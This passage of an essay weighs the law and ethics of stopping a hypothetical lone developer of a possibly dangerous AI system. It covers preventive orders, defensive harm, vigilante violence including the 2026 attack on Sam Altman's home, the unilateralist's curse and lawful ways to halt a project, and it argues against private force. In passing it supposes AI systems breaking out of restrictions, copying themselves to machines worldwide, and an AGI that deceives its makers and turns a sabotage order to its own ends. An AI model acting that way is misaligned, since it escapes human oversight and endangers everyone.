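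None of these offences fits the lone developer, who intends no crime. Legislators could instead ban anyone from running certain systems without a permit, much as they restrict explosives. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the developer meant any harm, and anyone who broke the ban would be punished for a completed offence. But the ban would have to be in force before the developer acted, and the invented case has no such ban.

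#### Restraint without a conviction

Officials who cannot prosecute may ask for a preventive order. Andrew Ashworth, a retired Oxford professor of criminal law, says English law has about 25 kinds (Tzannetaki and Billis, 2020, *Interview with Professors Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner*). If a civil court thinks someone is likely to be a danger to children, for example, it can order that person to stay away from playgrounds. Disobeying the order is a crime, often with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. UKRI's *Preventive Justice*, a summary of Ashworth and Zedner's research project, calls these "two-step" measures.

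Ashworth and Zedner object that someone can go to prison this way without a criminal court ever having tested the original suspicion. They call this problem "under-criminalisation" and argue that if the state imposes something like a penalty, it should also provide the protections of a criminal trial.

According to Carvalho (2015), *Review of Preventive justice*, Ashworth and Zedner's 2014 book gives the state both a duty to protect people from harm and a duty to respect the rights of those it restrains. They complain that the state usually puts protection first, and they want coercion to be a last resort. In an interview, Ashworth says he would allow offenders to be held for longer than their crimes deserve only in very limited cases, because the evidence used to justify it is weak. He entirely rejects Imprisonment for Public Protection, a sentence in England and Wales that kept many people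 in prison far beyond a proportionate term.

If a court followed these limits, the lone developer would get a hearing to answer the evidence. The order would cover only the risky run. A prison sentence for breaking it would require a full criminal trial, which should include the question of whether the order was justified.

Publicity could turn even a narrow order into something like a punishment. Nathan (2020) describes a case in which the police opposed publicly naming a man under an injunction. He reports that some commentators regard such orders as punishment, or something close to it, because they combine public censure with a loss of liberty. A court could reduce this problem by describing the run that must stop, without declaring the developer a danger to humanity.

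Carvalho criticises Ashworth and Zedner for judging prevention by the principles of punishment without looking hard enough at what justifies prevention itself. Quarantine supports his criticism. Health officials may confine someone with a contagious disease even if that person has done nothing wrong, but they need good evidence of infection and should release the person as soon as the danger passes. Like the patient, the lone developer means no harm. But a doctor can test for an infection, whereas nobody outside the project has examined the AI system. Officials would therefore have a better case for briefly holding the machines while someone examines the system than for confining the developer.

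### Defensive harm

A woman may push away an attacker before any court has convicted him, because she is defending herself rather than punishing him. Philosophers usually put four conditions on harming someone in defence. The harm must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would avert the threat, and proportionate to what it prevents. The threat must be imminent. The target must also be liable to defensive harm, meaning that through their own conduct they have lost the right not to be harmed to prevent the threat. Liability explains why the woman may injure her attacker but not a passer-by. The same conditions can guide police and other officials, though whether private individuals may act on them is a separate question.

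Proportionality gives the lone developer almost no protection, because nearly any injury to one person is small compared with the deaths of 8 billion, even when those deaths are heavily discounted for uncertainty. That protection therefore has to come mainly from necessity and liability.

The requirement of necessity gives the developer stronger protection in this case, because the developer depends on machines that a commercial provider can switch off. As long as switching them off would work, nobody can justify injuring or imprisoning the developer as defense.

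#### Responsibility without bad intentions

Jeff McMahan, whose *Killing in War* (2009) shaped much of the recent debate, thinks liability depends on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm. He does not require bad intentions. One of his examples is a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver chose to drive, knowing that it carried a small risk to others, so McMahan thinks the pedestrian may defend himself, even by killing her. But he thinks someone whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because that person has no reason to think that making a call could hurt anyone.

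The lone developer bears more responsibility than the careful driver, who took every reasonable precaution. The developer has heard that many experts fear such systems and has still refused to let anyone check this one. That refusal makes the developer's sincerity count for less.

Philosophers call someone who endangers others through no fault of their own an "innocent threat". An example is a man whom the wind blows off a cliff towards a sunbather. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that the sunbather may kill him to save her own life, since he would otherwise violate her right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka replied in 1994 that the falling man is no more responsible than a bystander, and that she may not kill a bystander to save herself. McMahan's account also protects the falling man, because he has not chosen to do anything risky. The lone developer could claim the same protection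 only if the danger were unforeseeable. A junior employee at the thousand-person company, who sees a tiny part of the work, would have a better claim.

The lone developer's best defence is that there may be no threat, whereas the pedestrian in McMahan's example can see a car coming towards him. If the AI system would never have hurt anyone, the developer has not lost any rights, and anyone who injured the developer acted wrongly, even if their fear was reasonable. If officials injured developers whose systems each had a 24% chance of being dangerous, about three in four of those developers would not have lost any rights.

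Officials could still argue that harming someone who had kept all their rights was the lesser evil, because the alternative was far worse. People generally accept this argument for small harms, such as breaking into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard, but they expect the person who broke in to pay for the damage. Likewise, officials who switched off a harmless project should compensate the developer. Compensation is easy to arrange for lost computing time, but it can only partly make up for a year in prison.

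#### Whether the threat has to be imminent

The best-known legal test of imminence comes from an incident in December 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". An eight-week deadline does not meet this test, because it leaves time to deliberate and several other means to choose from.

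Michael Walzer proposed a looser test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He would let a state strike first at an enemy that clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's first strike in 1967 met this standard. The lone developer does not intend to injure anyone, though the work is under way and waiting may well be dangerous. One could drop the intent condition for AI by arguing that an enemy's intentions matter mainly as evidence that harm is coming. Officials would then need other evidence, such as tests in which the system broke out of its restrictions.

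Some people think imminence matters only because it usually shows that defence is necessary. Suppose a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill her in a week, and her only chance to overpower him comes on the first morning. It seems absurd to tell her that she must wait until he picks up a knife. The legal scholar Paul Robinson used a similar case to argue against a strict imminence rule.

Kimberly Ferzan, a philosopher of law, argues that imminence is more than a sign of necessity because it helps identify the aggressor. Without a limit of this kind, people could claim self-defence against anyone who might attack them one day. The kidnapping example is not a complete reply to her, because the kidnapper is already an aggressor when he locks the prisoner up, while the lone developer has done nothing comparable.

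Even so, a strict rule that allows restraint only when harm is imminent makes little sense if the last chance to prevent the harm comes well before it. Suppose the system could copy itself to machines around the world in the third week and cause no visible harm until the tenth. By the time the harm was imminent, nobody could prevent it. A better test would be whether waiting would remove the last effective way to stop the threat.

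Anyone who expects a catastrophe can say that time is running out, so urgency is easy to abuse as a reason to restrain someone who has not yet done harm. Before stopping an AI project, officials should therefore have to name the event after which a stop would no longer work, such as connecting the system to the internet, and explain why. If they can't, they should keep investigating.

How early officials act also affects how much force is reasonable. In the second week, they have weaker evidence than they would in the eighth, but milder measures are more likely to work. A provider can suspend an account in minutes, while finding and seizing copies later might require armed raids in several countries. So the need to act early is usually a reason to choose a light, reversible measure, and seldom a reason to harm the developer.

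### Imposing a risk without asking

Exposing people to a grave risk may already wrong them, even if they escape unharmed. The discussion so far has left this out by assuming that any wrong lies in the future. In August 2025, Häggström gave the example of a taxi that arrives at a drawbridge that has just begun to lift. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including your two closest family members.

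Häggström compared the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out. He acknowledged that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes. But he thought Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back, because vastly more lives were at stake, nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and the driver had at least asked his passengers.

Suppose the driver jumps the gap without asking his passengers and lands safely. He has still wronged them, and many legal systems would treat what he did as a crime, such as dangerous driving or reckless endangerment. The paradox of prepunishment doesn't arise, because a court can punish him for the jump itself without showing that there would have been a crash.

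The same reasoning could apply to a developer, but only once the developer has exposed people to the risk. A driver who is still thinking about the jump has not endangered anyone, and a developer writing code on an isolated computer probably hasn't either. The exposure begins when the system first runs with a route to the outside world, which may already have happened.

The usual objection is that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to. Everyone who drives to work exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death. The legal scholar George Fletcher partly answered this in 1972 by arguing that people should be liable for harm from risks that greatly exceed those they face in return. Drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another. The rest of us impose no similar risk on the lone developer, even though the developer would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else.

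The size of the risk also matters. If the project has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, about the same as from driving a few hundred miles. No individual has much of a complaint about that, however large the expected death toll across humanity. If the chance is 1%, everyone on Earth faces the same odds as the passengers in the taxi, and the comparison with ordinary driving no longer works. Governments also license drivers and make them carry insurance, but no insurer could compensate anyone for human extinction.

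Häggström concludes that the leading AI companies are acting impermissibly. A developer might reply that somebody else would impose the same risk anyway. Häggström lists this among the companies' likely motives, but he stresses that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. He proposes strict regulation, first in the United States and then through binding international agreements. He does not call for the people responsible to be imprisoned, and justifying punishment by the state would take a further argument beyond showing that they acted wrongly. Courts would have to find that the risk was serious and that the developer knew or should have known about it.

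### What could be done to the lone developer

The table shows how each approach applies to the developer now, with eight weeks left, no inspection, no evidence of harm and no law against the project.

| Approach | Punish the developer | Detain the developer | Order the risky run to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retributivism | No, because there is no offence | Not as punishment | Possible, but on other grounds |
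| Utilitarianism | Only if the benefits outweigh the harm | Only if the benefits outweigh the harm | Yes, if the expected benefits outweigh the costs |
| Attempts and preparatory offences | No, because there is no criminal intention | No | Not by these offences alone |
| Preventive orders within Ashworth and Zedner's limits | No | Only as a last resort, with strong evidence | Yes, after a fair hearing |
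| Defensive harm | No | Only if the threat is real and nothing milder would work | Yes, if it is needed to avert a credible threat |
| Risk imposed without consent | Only if the developer has broken an existing law by endangering people | Not on this ground alone | Yes, if the run would impose a serious risk |

Only utilitarians might punish the developer now. Switching off the machines would prevent most of the harm, so prison would do little more to prevent harm in this case, but it might frighten other developers into accepting inspections. A utilitarian would have to take that benefit seriously even if this developer's system were harmless, and many people would see that as a good reason to reject utilitarianism.

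The case for a temporary order is much stronger, because such an order requires no proof of bad intentions and a court can lift it if inspectors find nothing wrong. If eight weeks proved too short for a full hearing, a judge could impose a brief freeze first and hear the developer's side within days.

If the developer then secretly moved the system to another provider, the court could punish the disobedience without having to predict a catastrophe. Detention would also be easier to defend, because a milder measure would already have failed. It would still require evidence that the system was dangerous, and it should end once officials had secured the copies.

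A court could give the thousand-person company the same order. The court would have even less reason to detain anyone, since the company has offices, bank accounts and managers who can answer for it. Detaining the developer who publishes everything would be very hard to justify as necessary, because strangers already have copies of the work.

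## Whether private individuals may use force

In most countries, people may legally use reasonable force to protect a stranger from an attack without waiting for a judge. Suppose an outsider believes that the lone developer's system may kill everyone and that no court will act within eight weeks. If people may knock down a mugger to save one victim, it can seem that the outsider may do far more to save 8 billion.

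The argument that the risk of extinction from AI would justify private violence comes mostly from critics of the AI safety movement, who use it to discredit the fear of extinction. People who have that fear rarely make the argument. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) describes critics who reason that the belief in extinction must be false because someone could use it to justify violence. A related complaint is that the warnings cannot be sincere, because people who really expected everyone to die would already have turned to violence.

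Rejecting a claim because someone might misuse it is a fallacy. The complaint that people who sincerely feared a catastrophe would turn to violence is better, but it assumes that violence would prevent the catastrophe. As Yudkowsky points out, many people in 1945 feared that every country would get nuclear weapons and eventually use them. They worked on treaties rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, because attacks would have done nothing about the reasons countries had for wanting bombs.

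Someone who thinks a project may kill everyone should be able to explain to critics why the ordinary moral permission to defend others doesn't extend to attacking the people building it.

### An early debate

Members of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, argued about whether private individuals may use force in a 2011 thread called *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*. Sarah Connor is the heroine of the *Terminator* films who, in the second film, sets out to kill an engineer whose work will lead to a war with machines. The poster who started the thread reasoned that an AI that cares nothing for people is probably easier to build than a safe one, so a careless builder would probably finish first. The poster could see only a "morally abhorrent" solution and asked for a better one. After several alarmed replies, the poster removed most of the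 original post and explained that it had been an armchair question.

One commenter came close to defending force. Another had quoted a maxim that a bad argument should get a counterargument and never a bullet, and this commenter objected to the "never". The commenter gave the example of an orator in a slave-owning country who is winning support for atrocities against the slaves. Arguing with him would only get his opponents punished, so the commenter thought it would be right to kill him. The commenter also saw no sense in letting an enemy strike first when that strike might end the fight.

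But the same person felt unqualified to decide this about a real AI project, and would only have alerted the intelligence agencies and competent AI researchers. This is a large concession, because the example of the orator shows at most that a rule against killing has exceptions, and leaves open who may decide when one applies.

In the film, Connor also knows something nobody could know in real life, because a visitor from the future has told her what the engineer's work will do. An outsider has only the lone developer's announcement and refusal to go on, which falls well short of the conditions for defensive harm described earlier.

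Some commenters worried that the discussion itself was dangerous. One said that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, had reported at least two death threats from people who had read arguments about AI risk. Another replied that the idea would keep coming back, and that hiding the thread also hid the arguments against violence. Both points were reasonable, and the second has held up fairly well.

### The attack of April 2026

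On April 10, 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a 20-year-old man from Texas allegedly threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. Nobody was hurt at either place. Authorities say he had written about AI as a danger to humanity, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

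Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the man faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, because prosecutors allege that he tried to kill both Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison, and he also faces separate federal charges. He pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender has called the case a property crime at most and attributes his actions to a mental health crisis. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June the police were looking into whether he had had help.

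At a hearing on July 8, the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the defence lawyer said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it at that stage.

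Groups that campaign against advanced AI condemned the attack. PauseAI, which wants development to pause until safety measures catch up, said the suspect had no role in the organisation. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators flagged one as "ambiguous", according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told it would. It also said it had removed its co-founders after they made provocative statements about violence the year before.

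OpenAI said that violence against anyone has no place in a democracy, whichever AI company they work for and whichever side of the debate they are on. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* describes how the company's staff then argued in public about how far critics were to blame. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", but softened his objection after reading Lehane's remarks in full.

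In his essay, written after the attack, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that critics should keep quiet in case an unstable person overreacts. He thinks leaders of a movement have a duty to ask their supporters to stay peaceful, but cannot succeed every time. This seems right, provided the leaders say clearly what they oppose. If AI might kill everyone, forbidding people to mention it seems unlikely to protect them.

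### Whether force would achieve anything

Yudkowsky's main reply to the challenge is that unlawful violence could not prevent extinction, however desperate the person who used it, because creators are replaceable and others would do the same work if one stopped. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he leads, Yudkowsky expects that the company would fire and replace him. If Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would go to other companies, which would also buy any chips Google no longer wanted, since demand exceeds what the chipmaker Nvidia can supply.

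He also says that small successes don't add up as they do in other causes. Preventing one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm. But if superintelligence would kill everyone, stopping 5% of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save 5% of the people. In the break-even rule used earlier, r would be close to zero.

A delay in AI development is useful if people spend it making AI safer, but an attack that causes a delay could also make an international agreement less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that halting one company would delay the field enough to lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that an international agreement would lower it by 10 points. An attack that made the agreement one percentage point less likely would cancel the whole gain from the delay. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but an attack could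 easily do that much damage to negotiations between governments.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that someone who attacks one developer might hope to frighten the others. Pointing out that the victim would be replaced doesn't answer this, because the potential replacements could all be frightened too. The answer has to be that frightened developers would probably behave worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that executives who feared for their lives would hurry to finish, and that companies would cancel outside audits and treat worried employees as security threats. Violence might also leave AI development to the least cautious people, if they are the most willing to carry on under threat.

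#### A creator nobody could replace

A lone creator might not be replaceable. Yudkowsky's claim that no single researcher holds the secret to superintelligence is about today's AI industry, and it could be false of someone who had found a method that nobody else was close to finding. Stopping that person might remove most of the risk for years.

It is hard to identify a lone developer who is both dangerous and irreplaceable. If the developer has built on a published model, others can do the same, and if the developer claims a unique method, outsiders have only the developer's word that it exists. Suppose that 1 in 100 announcements of a dangerous AI is accurate, and that 1 in 5 of the accurate ones depends on a method nobody else will find soon. Then only 1 announcement in 500 would come from a dangerous developer whom others could not soon replace. In the other 499 cases, the victim of an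 attack would be harmless or easy to replace.

Even in the remaining case, attacking the developer would be a poor way to stop the system. The rented machines would keep running, and the only person who understood them might be dead. A commenter in the *Sarah Connor* thread added that a developer who trusted the system and feared an attack could set it to start if he died. Killing him would then start the system, when one more conversation might have changed his mind. Breaking the machines would be a lesser wrong than injuring a person, but it would also harm the provider's other customers, who might include hospitals. The provider can suspend the account without any of these risks.

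The creator is replaceable in both variants of the case, because strangers could continue the published work and rivals would take on the company's chips and staff.

#### What research on violent movements has found

Yudkowsky also says statistics show nonviolent movements achieving their aims more often, especially in countries with functioning police. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think the main reason is that peaceful campaigns attract many more participants, which makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

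The comparison has problems. Movements don't choose their methods at random, and some take up arms because peaceful protest has already failed against the regime they face. Many campaigns in the nonviolent group also included riots. Both kinds of campaign have succeeded less often in recent years. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that 8% of violent campaigns and fewer than 34% of nonviolent ones had succeeded since 2010.

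A more basic limitation is that these campaigns involved at least a thousand people and tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or create a new state. A lone attacker who wants to stop AI resembles none of them. Research on terrorism offers a closer comparison. A 2006 study by the political scientist Max Abrahms found that 28 groups on a US government list had achieved 7% of their 42 policy aims, though the list may have left out successful groups. Robert Pape had earlier counted significant concessions after 6 of 11 suicide campaigns. However, most of those campaigns wanted a government to give up territory, and no single government can grant a worldwide halt to AI.

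For people who want new laws, how violence affects voters may matter most. Omar Wasow found in 2020 that nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s raised the Democratic vote among white people who lived near them, while violent ones lowered it and probably tipped the 1968 presidential election to Richard Nixon. However, Ryan Enos and colleagues found in 2019 that support for spending on public schools rose in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot.

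Violence might also help peaceful campaigners by making them look reasonable. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford, told Duffy that radical outbursts have given moderates more credibility in the past, and that the movement against AI was gaining visibility and influence even as people criticised its fringe. The evidence for this "radical flank" effect is mixed. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found in 2015 that an armed group fighting alongside a nonviolent campaign gave the campaign no advantage on average and tended to reduce participation in it.

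One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the literature on protests, was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40% confident that they backfire. He was 90% confident that peaceful protests work. Another commenter replied that such reviews are biased, because violent groups that win can intimidate people into not calling them violent, and few scholars want to publish a paper in favour of violence. *Rejecting Violence* has a similar weakness. It lists 18 ways violence could make matters worse but gives no data for any of them, and its author admits leaving out the best case for the other side for fear that people would quote it out of context.

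The research gives little reason to expect that an attack on an AI developer would help, and some reason to expect that it would do harm. It cannot show that violence never works, so resting the whole case against violence on the statistics is an unnecessary risk.

### Whether force would be wrong even if it worked

Other replies don't depend on the attack failing. Yudkowsky accepts that all law ultimately rests on force, including the international ban on superintelligence that he wants. But people can foresee lawful force and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes can be confident that the police won't come to collect the money. The rules come from a short list of authorities, and even people who think the rules are unjust can usually learn what they are.

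A lone developer facing private attackers has no way to find out what each of them will tolerate, and no hearing at which to correct a mistake. One stranger may think that any research on AI agents deserves violence, while another objects only to releasing a finished system. People have a reasonable claim not to live at the mercy of strangers' private judgements, and an attacker violates that claim even if the attack works.

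One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that he treats "lawful" as if it meant "done by the state". The reader argues that Parliament's cause was legitimate when it fought Charles I in the 1640s because it upheld rules that the king was breaking. Governments can also be violent in ways that nobody can foresee. The objection is correct, and it means that holding office isn't enough to make someone's use of force lawful. An official who seized the developer's machines without any legal basis would have the same problem as the vigilante. But the objection doesn't justify the vigilante, who isn't upholding any public rule against the project and answers to nobody.

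Predictable rules may seem unimportant compared with human extinction. If harming an innocent person can sometimes be the lesser evil, the argument for predictable rules probably can't rule out violence in every imaginable case. Most people would find it hard to condemn a single violent act by someone who truly knew that it would save everyone and that nothing milder would. Whether such an act could be justified therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone could ever know this.

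#### Distrust of one's own certainty

Participants in the *Sarah Connor* thread described people as "running on corrupted hardware", meaning that people are good at finding moral reasons for what they already want to do and bad at noticing that they are doing it. One commenter observed that countless people have become convinced they must kill a nonviolent person to save the world, and that there is no evidence any of them was right. Feeling certain is therefore poor evidence of being right, because those who were wrong felt certain too.

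The German officers' attempt to kill Hitler in 1944 is a weak precedent for attacking the creator of an unfinished AI. Hitler was violent, and the officers already knew he was responsible for mass murder. The attacker in the AI case would have to rely on a long chain of predictions about a system that nobody outside the project has examined.

Officials can also make mistakes. The same commenter mentions the Cuban missile crisis and the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly doubted a warning of American missiles. On this view, an intelligence agency that felt sure an AI project was about to destroy the world might also be wrong. That is a fair criticism of secret state action. Courts at least let the accused answer, and a judge with no stake in the theory can ask for better evidence.

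Keeping the rule also preserves trust. A participant in the thread pointed out that if people predictably abandon their ethics whenever they think the world is at stake, even their allies will stop trusting them at those moments. Safety researchers need companies to show them unreleased systems and governments to believe their warnings. Both are less likely if an alarmed researcher might turn violent.

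### The unilateralist's curse

Self-doubt is especially important when many people could each act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air, and any one of them can publish the details. If one scientist wrongly thinks publication would do more good than harm, the details will be published even if all the others disagree.

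Suppose the lone developer's system is harmless, and 500 people are watching. Each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that somebody must stop it by force. The chance that all 500 hold back is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one attacks is about 99.3%.

| Number of observers | Chance that someone acts if each errs 0.1% of the time | Chance that someone acts if each errs 1% of the time |
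|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% |

To keep the chance of an attack below 1% with 500 observers, each would have to be wrong in fewer than about one in 50,000 cases. This assumes that their mistakes are independent. If they all read the same alarming article and either all believe it or all reject it, the probability of an attack falls back to 1%. Real observers share some of their information, so the true figure would lie in between.

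The person who acts is also likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefit of acting. Suppose an attack would do 2.33 units of net harm, and each observer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each observer then has about a 1% chance of thinking the attack would do net good. The most optimistic of 500 observers overestimates its value by about 3 units on average, and so expects a net benefit of about 0.7 units. He might be intelligent and well meaning, and might have reasoned as carefully as everyone else.

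Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others have decided. They could talk to one another, or leave the decision to a body that acts for all of them. If the 500 observers voted and a majority had to agree before anyone acted, at least 251 of them would have to be wrong for the group to act wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, this would almost never happen. A vote wouldn't help much if the developer's boast had fooled everyone in the same way.

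#### The creator who proceeds alone

The same reasoning applies to a lone developer. Suppose 500 people are able to build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly judging it safe. There is a 99.3% chance that at least one of them will build it, even though nearly all of them judge it correctly. A developer who goes ahead while equally capable people hold back should suspect that he is just more optimistic than they are.

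He might answer that most of the others held back because they lacked the skill or the money. Those people don't count, since they never had to decide. He might also say that nothing new would exist if inventors always waited for the most cautious person to agree. But the curse is a reason to find out what most informed people think before doing something irreversible that could harm everyone, not a reason to obey the most cautious person. If any one of 500 people could veto a project, then by the same arithmetic they would almost certainly block good ones.

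By turning away outside researchers, the lone developer has rejected the easiest way to learn whether the system only looks safe to the person who built it. The company with a thousand staff can consult more people, but if they all depend on the company for their salaries and see the same test results, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent people. A would-be vigilante and a secretive developer make much the same mistake, since each risks other people's lives on a judgement that nobody else has checked.

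### Companies that plan to stop their rivals

Some people in AI safety have suggested that a company should use force, in what they call a "pivotal act". The first team to build a safe AGI would use it to shut down all other AGI projects, for example by sabotaging their computers, before a less careful team could build an unsafe one. This would avoid one weakness of the lone attacker's plan, because stopping all rivals at once would leave nobody to take their place.

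The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against such plans in 2022. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that the world may need some way to shut down unsafe projects, but he doesn't think it follows that the team that builds AGI has to do this itself. Well before it could do so, the team could show its systems to influential outsiders who had doubted that they were possible, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

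He also thinks the plan does damage long before anyone carries it out. Other companies would learn of it from departing employees and fear for their property, and possibly their safety, so they would race harder. The team would have trouble cooperating with outsiders and might suspect its new recruits. Once it had a powerful system, it would feel pressure to use it before a rival could respond. These harms would arise even if the final act were certain to work, so they are harder to dismiss than the usual warning that violence fails.

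Critch's case depends on outsiders responding to evidence in time, and the record so far is mixed. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises to outside evaluators within about two months of the Hugging Face breach, which is faster than a sceptic might have predicted. But promised access does not give evaluators the power to shut down unsafe projects. If outsiders were too slow, a team that had AGI would face a dilemma. Ordering the AGI to carry out an enormous act of sabotage would mean trusting an untested system, and an AGI that had deceived its makers could use the order for its own ends.

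### If the law refuses to act

People who accept all this may still ask what happens if governments refuse to act. AI companies have a lot of money for lobbying. One of Yudkowsky's readers thinks political violence makes sense only when people have no other way, such as democratic elections, to bring about change. The American colonists could say they had no other way because they had no seats in Parliament.

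The colonists are a weak precedent for a private attack on an AI developer. The Continental Congress was a body of delegates that set out its complaints in public and claimed to defend established legal rights. Nobody has chosen a private attacker to represent them. In a democracy, that person can also vote, protest, publish and go to court, so they have a political say even if they have lost the argument or not yet won it.

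Using force would also be difficult in practice. A government may well refuse to restrain AI because it considers AI vital to its economy or army. Anyone who tried to stop AI development by force would then have to overcome that government and others that share its view. Persuading a legislature is hard, but much easier than overcoming several governments.

Besides writing letters, people who think the authorities are failing can refuse to work on the project, expose it, or break a minor law in public and accept the penalty. A hunger strike goes further. One commenter on *Rejecting Violence* called it borderline violent because it would put enormous guilt on the developers. But it is still acceptable, because the striker bears the physical harm himself and leaves the developers free to decide.

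None of these methods is certain to work within eight weeks, and all of them could fail in a case where the system turns out to be deadly. Someone outside the project could not tell that case from the many in which the developer was bluffing. If the provider, the police and a judge have all heard the warning and decided not to act, they may have been careless, or they may have noticed that the evidence was thin. Their refusal is not new evidence that the system is dangerous, and it gives the person who wants to use force some reason to reconsider.

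## Lawful ways to halt a project

The company that rents computers to the lone developer could switch them off within minutes. A prosecutor might need a year to bring a case, and would have trouble finding an offence to charge. The table lists other lawful ways to stop the project, roughly in order of how much they take from the developer.

| Means | Evidence needed | How reversible it is | How it usually fails |
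|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A reason for concern | Completely | The developer disagrees |
| Refusal by colleagues | What they have seen at work | Completely, if they return | Others take their jobs |
| Report to an authority | A specific account of the danger | Mostly, though suspicion may linger | No authority has the power or the will to act |
| Withdrawal of funds or computing power | Enough to satisfy a funder or a rental contract | Quickly, if the provider keeps the data | The developer finds another supplier |
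| Compulsory inspection | Legal grounds for suspicion | Mostly, but secrets may leak | The developer withholds records, or inspectors miss the fault |
| Court order | A probable breach of the law and probable harm | A judge can lift it, but lost time is gone | It comes too late, or the developer disobeys |
| Seizure | Usually good grounds to expect evidence of a crime | Officials can return machines, but work may be lost | Copies exist elsewhere |
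| Prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Hardly at all after a prison sentence | No offence fits, or the harm has happened |

The order can change with the circumstances. A short inspection may harm a developer less than losing the only machines the project can afford. Private measures also need less evidence than official ones. A funder can withdraw because of a rumour, and the developer may get no hearing.

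Persuasion has halted research before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked other scientists to put off certain experiments that spliced genes into bacteria. Scientists largely complied, and seven months later a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company did. These companies would have been giving up their main business while rivals carried on, whereas the biologists were a small community giving up a few experiments.

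A lone developer has no colleagues who could refuse to do the work, and where there are colleagues, their refusal has a mixed record too. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire, but other contractors continued the work. Staff can also reverse a board's attempt to intervene. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

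The provider is in a much better position because it can see how many chips a customer rents, how heavily they run and how much data leaves them, usually without opening the customer's files. If it suspends the account, it should keep a copy of everything. Deleting the work would punish a developer who may have done nothing wrong and destroy the evidence that could settle the question.

### The mildest measure that would work

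Officials should use the least restrictive means that would work. British judges applied a version of this rule to a preventive measure in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. In 2009 the Treasury barred financial firms in the UK from dealing with an Iranian bank that it suspected of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013. Among other things, the judges asked whether the Treasury could have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising its aim. The majority thought it arbitrary to single out one bank for a risk that other Iranian banks also posed, and held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order. An AI developer could also complain of being singled out if officials stopped its project and left similar ones alone.

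The break-even rule used earlier can show when a harsher measure is worth adding, by comparing the extra risk it removes with the extra loss it causes. Suppose suspending the developer's account removes 80% of the risk and causes a loss of one unit, and seizing the developer's own computers as well would remove another 5 percentage points and cause a further loss of 20 units. The suspension is worth it if p × H, the expected harm from leaving the project alone, is above 1.25 units, but the seizure is worth adding only if p × H is above 400.

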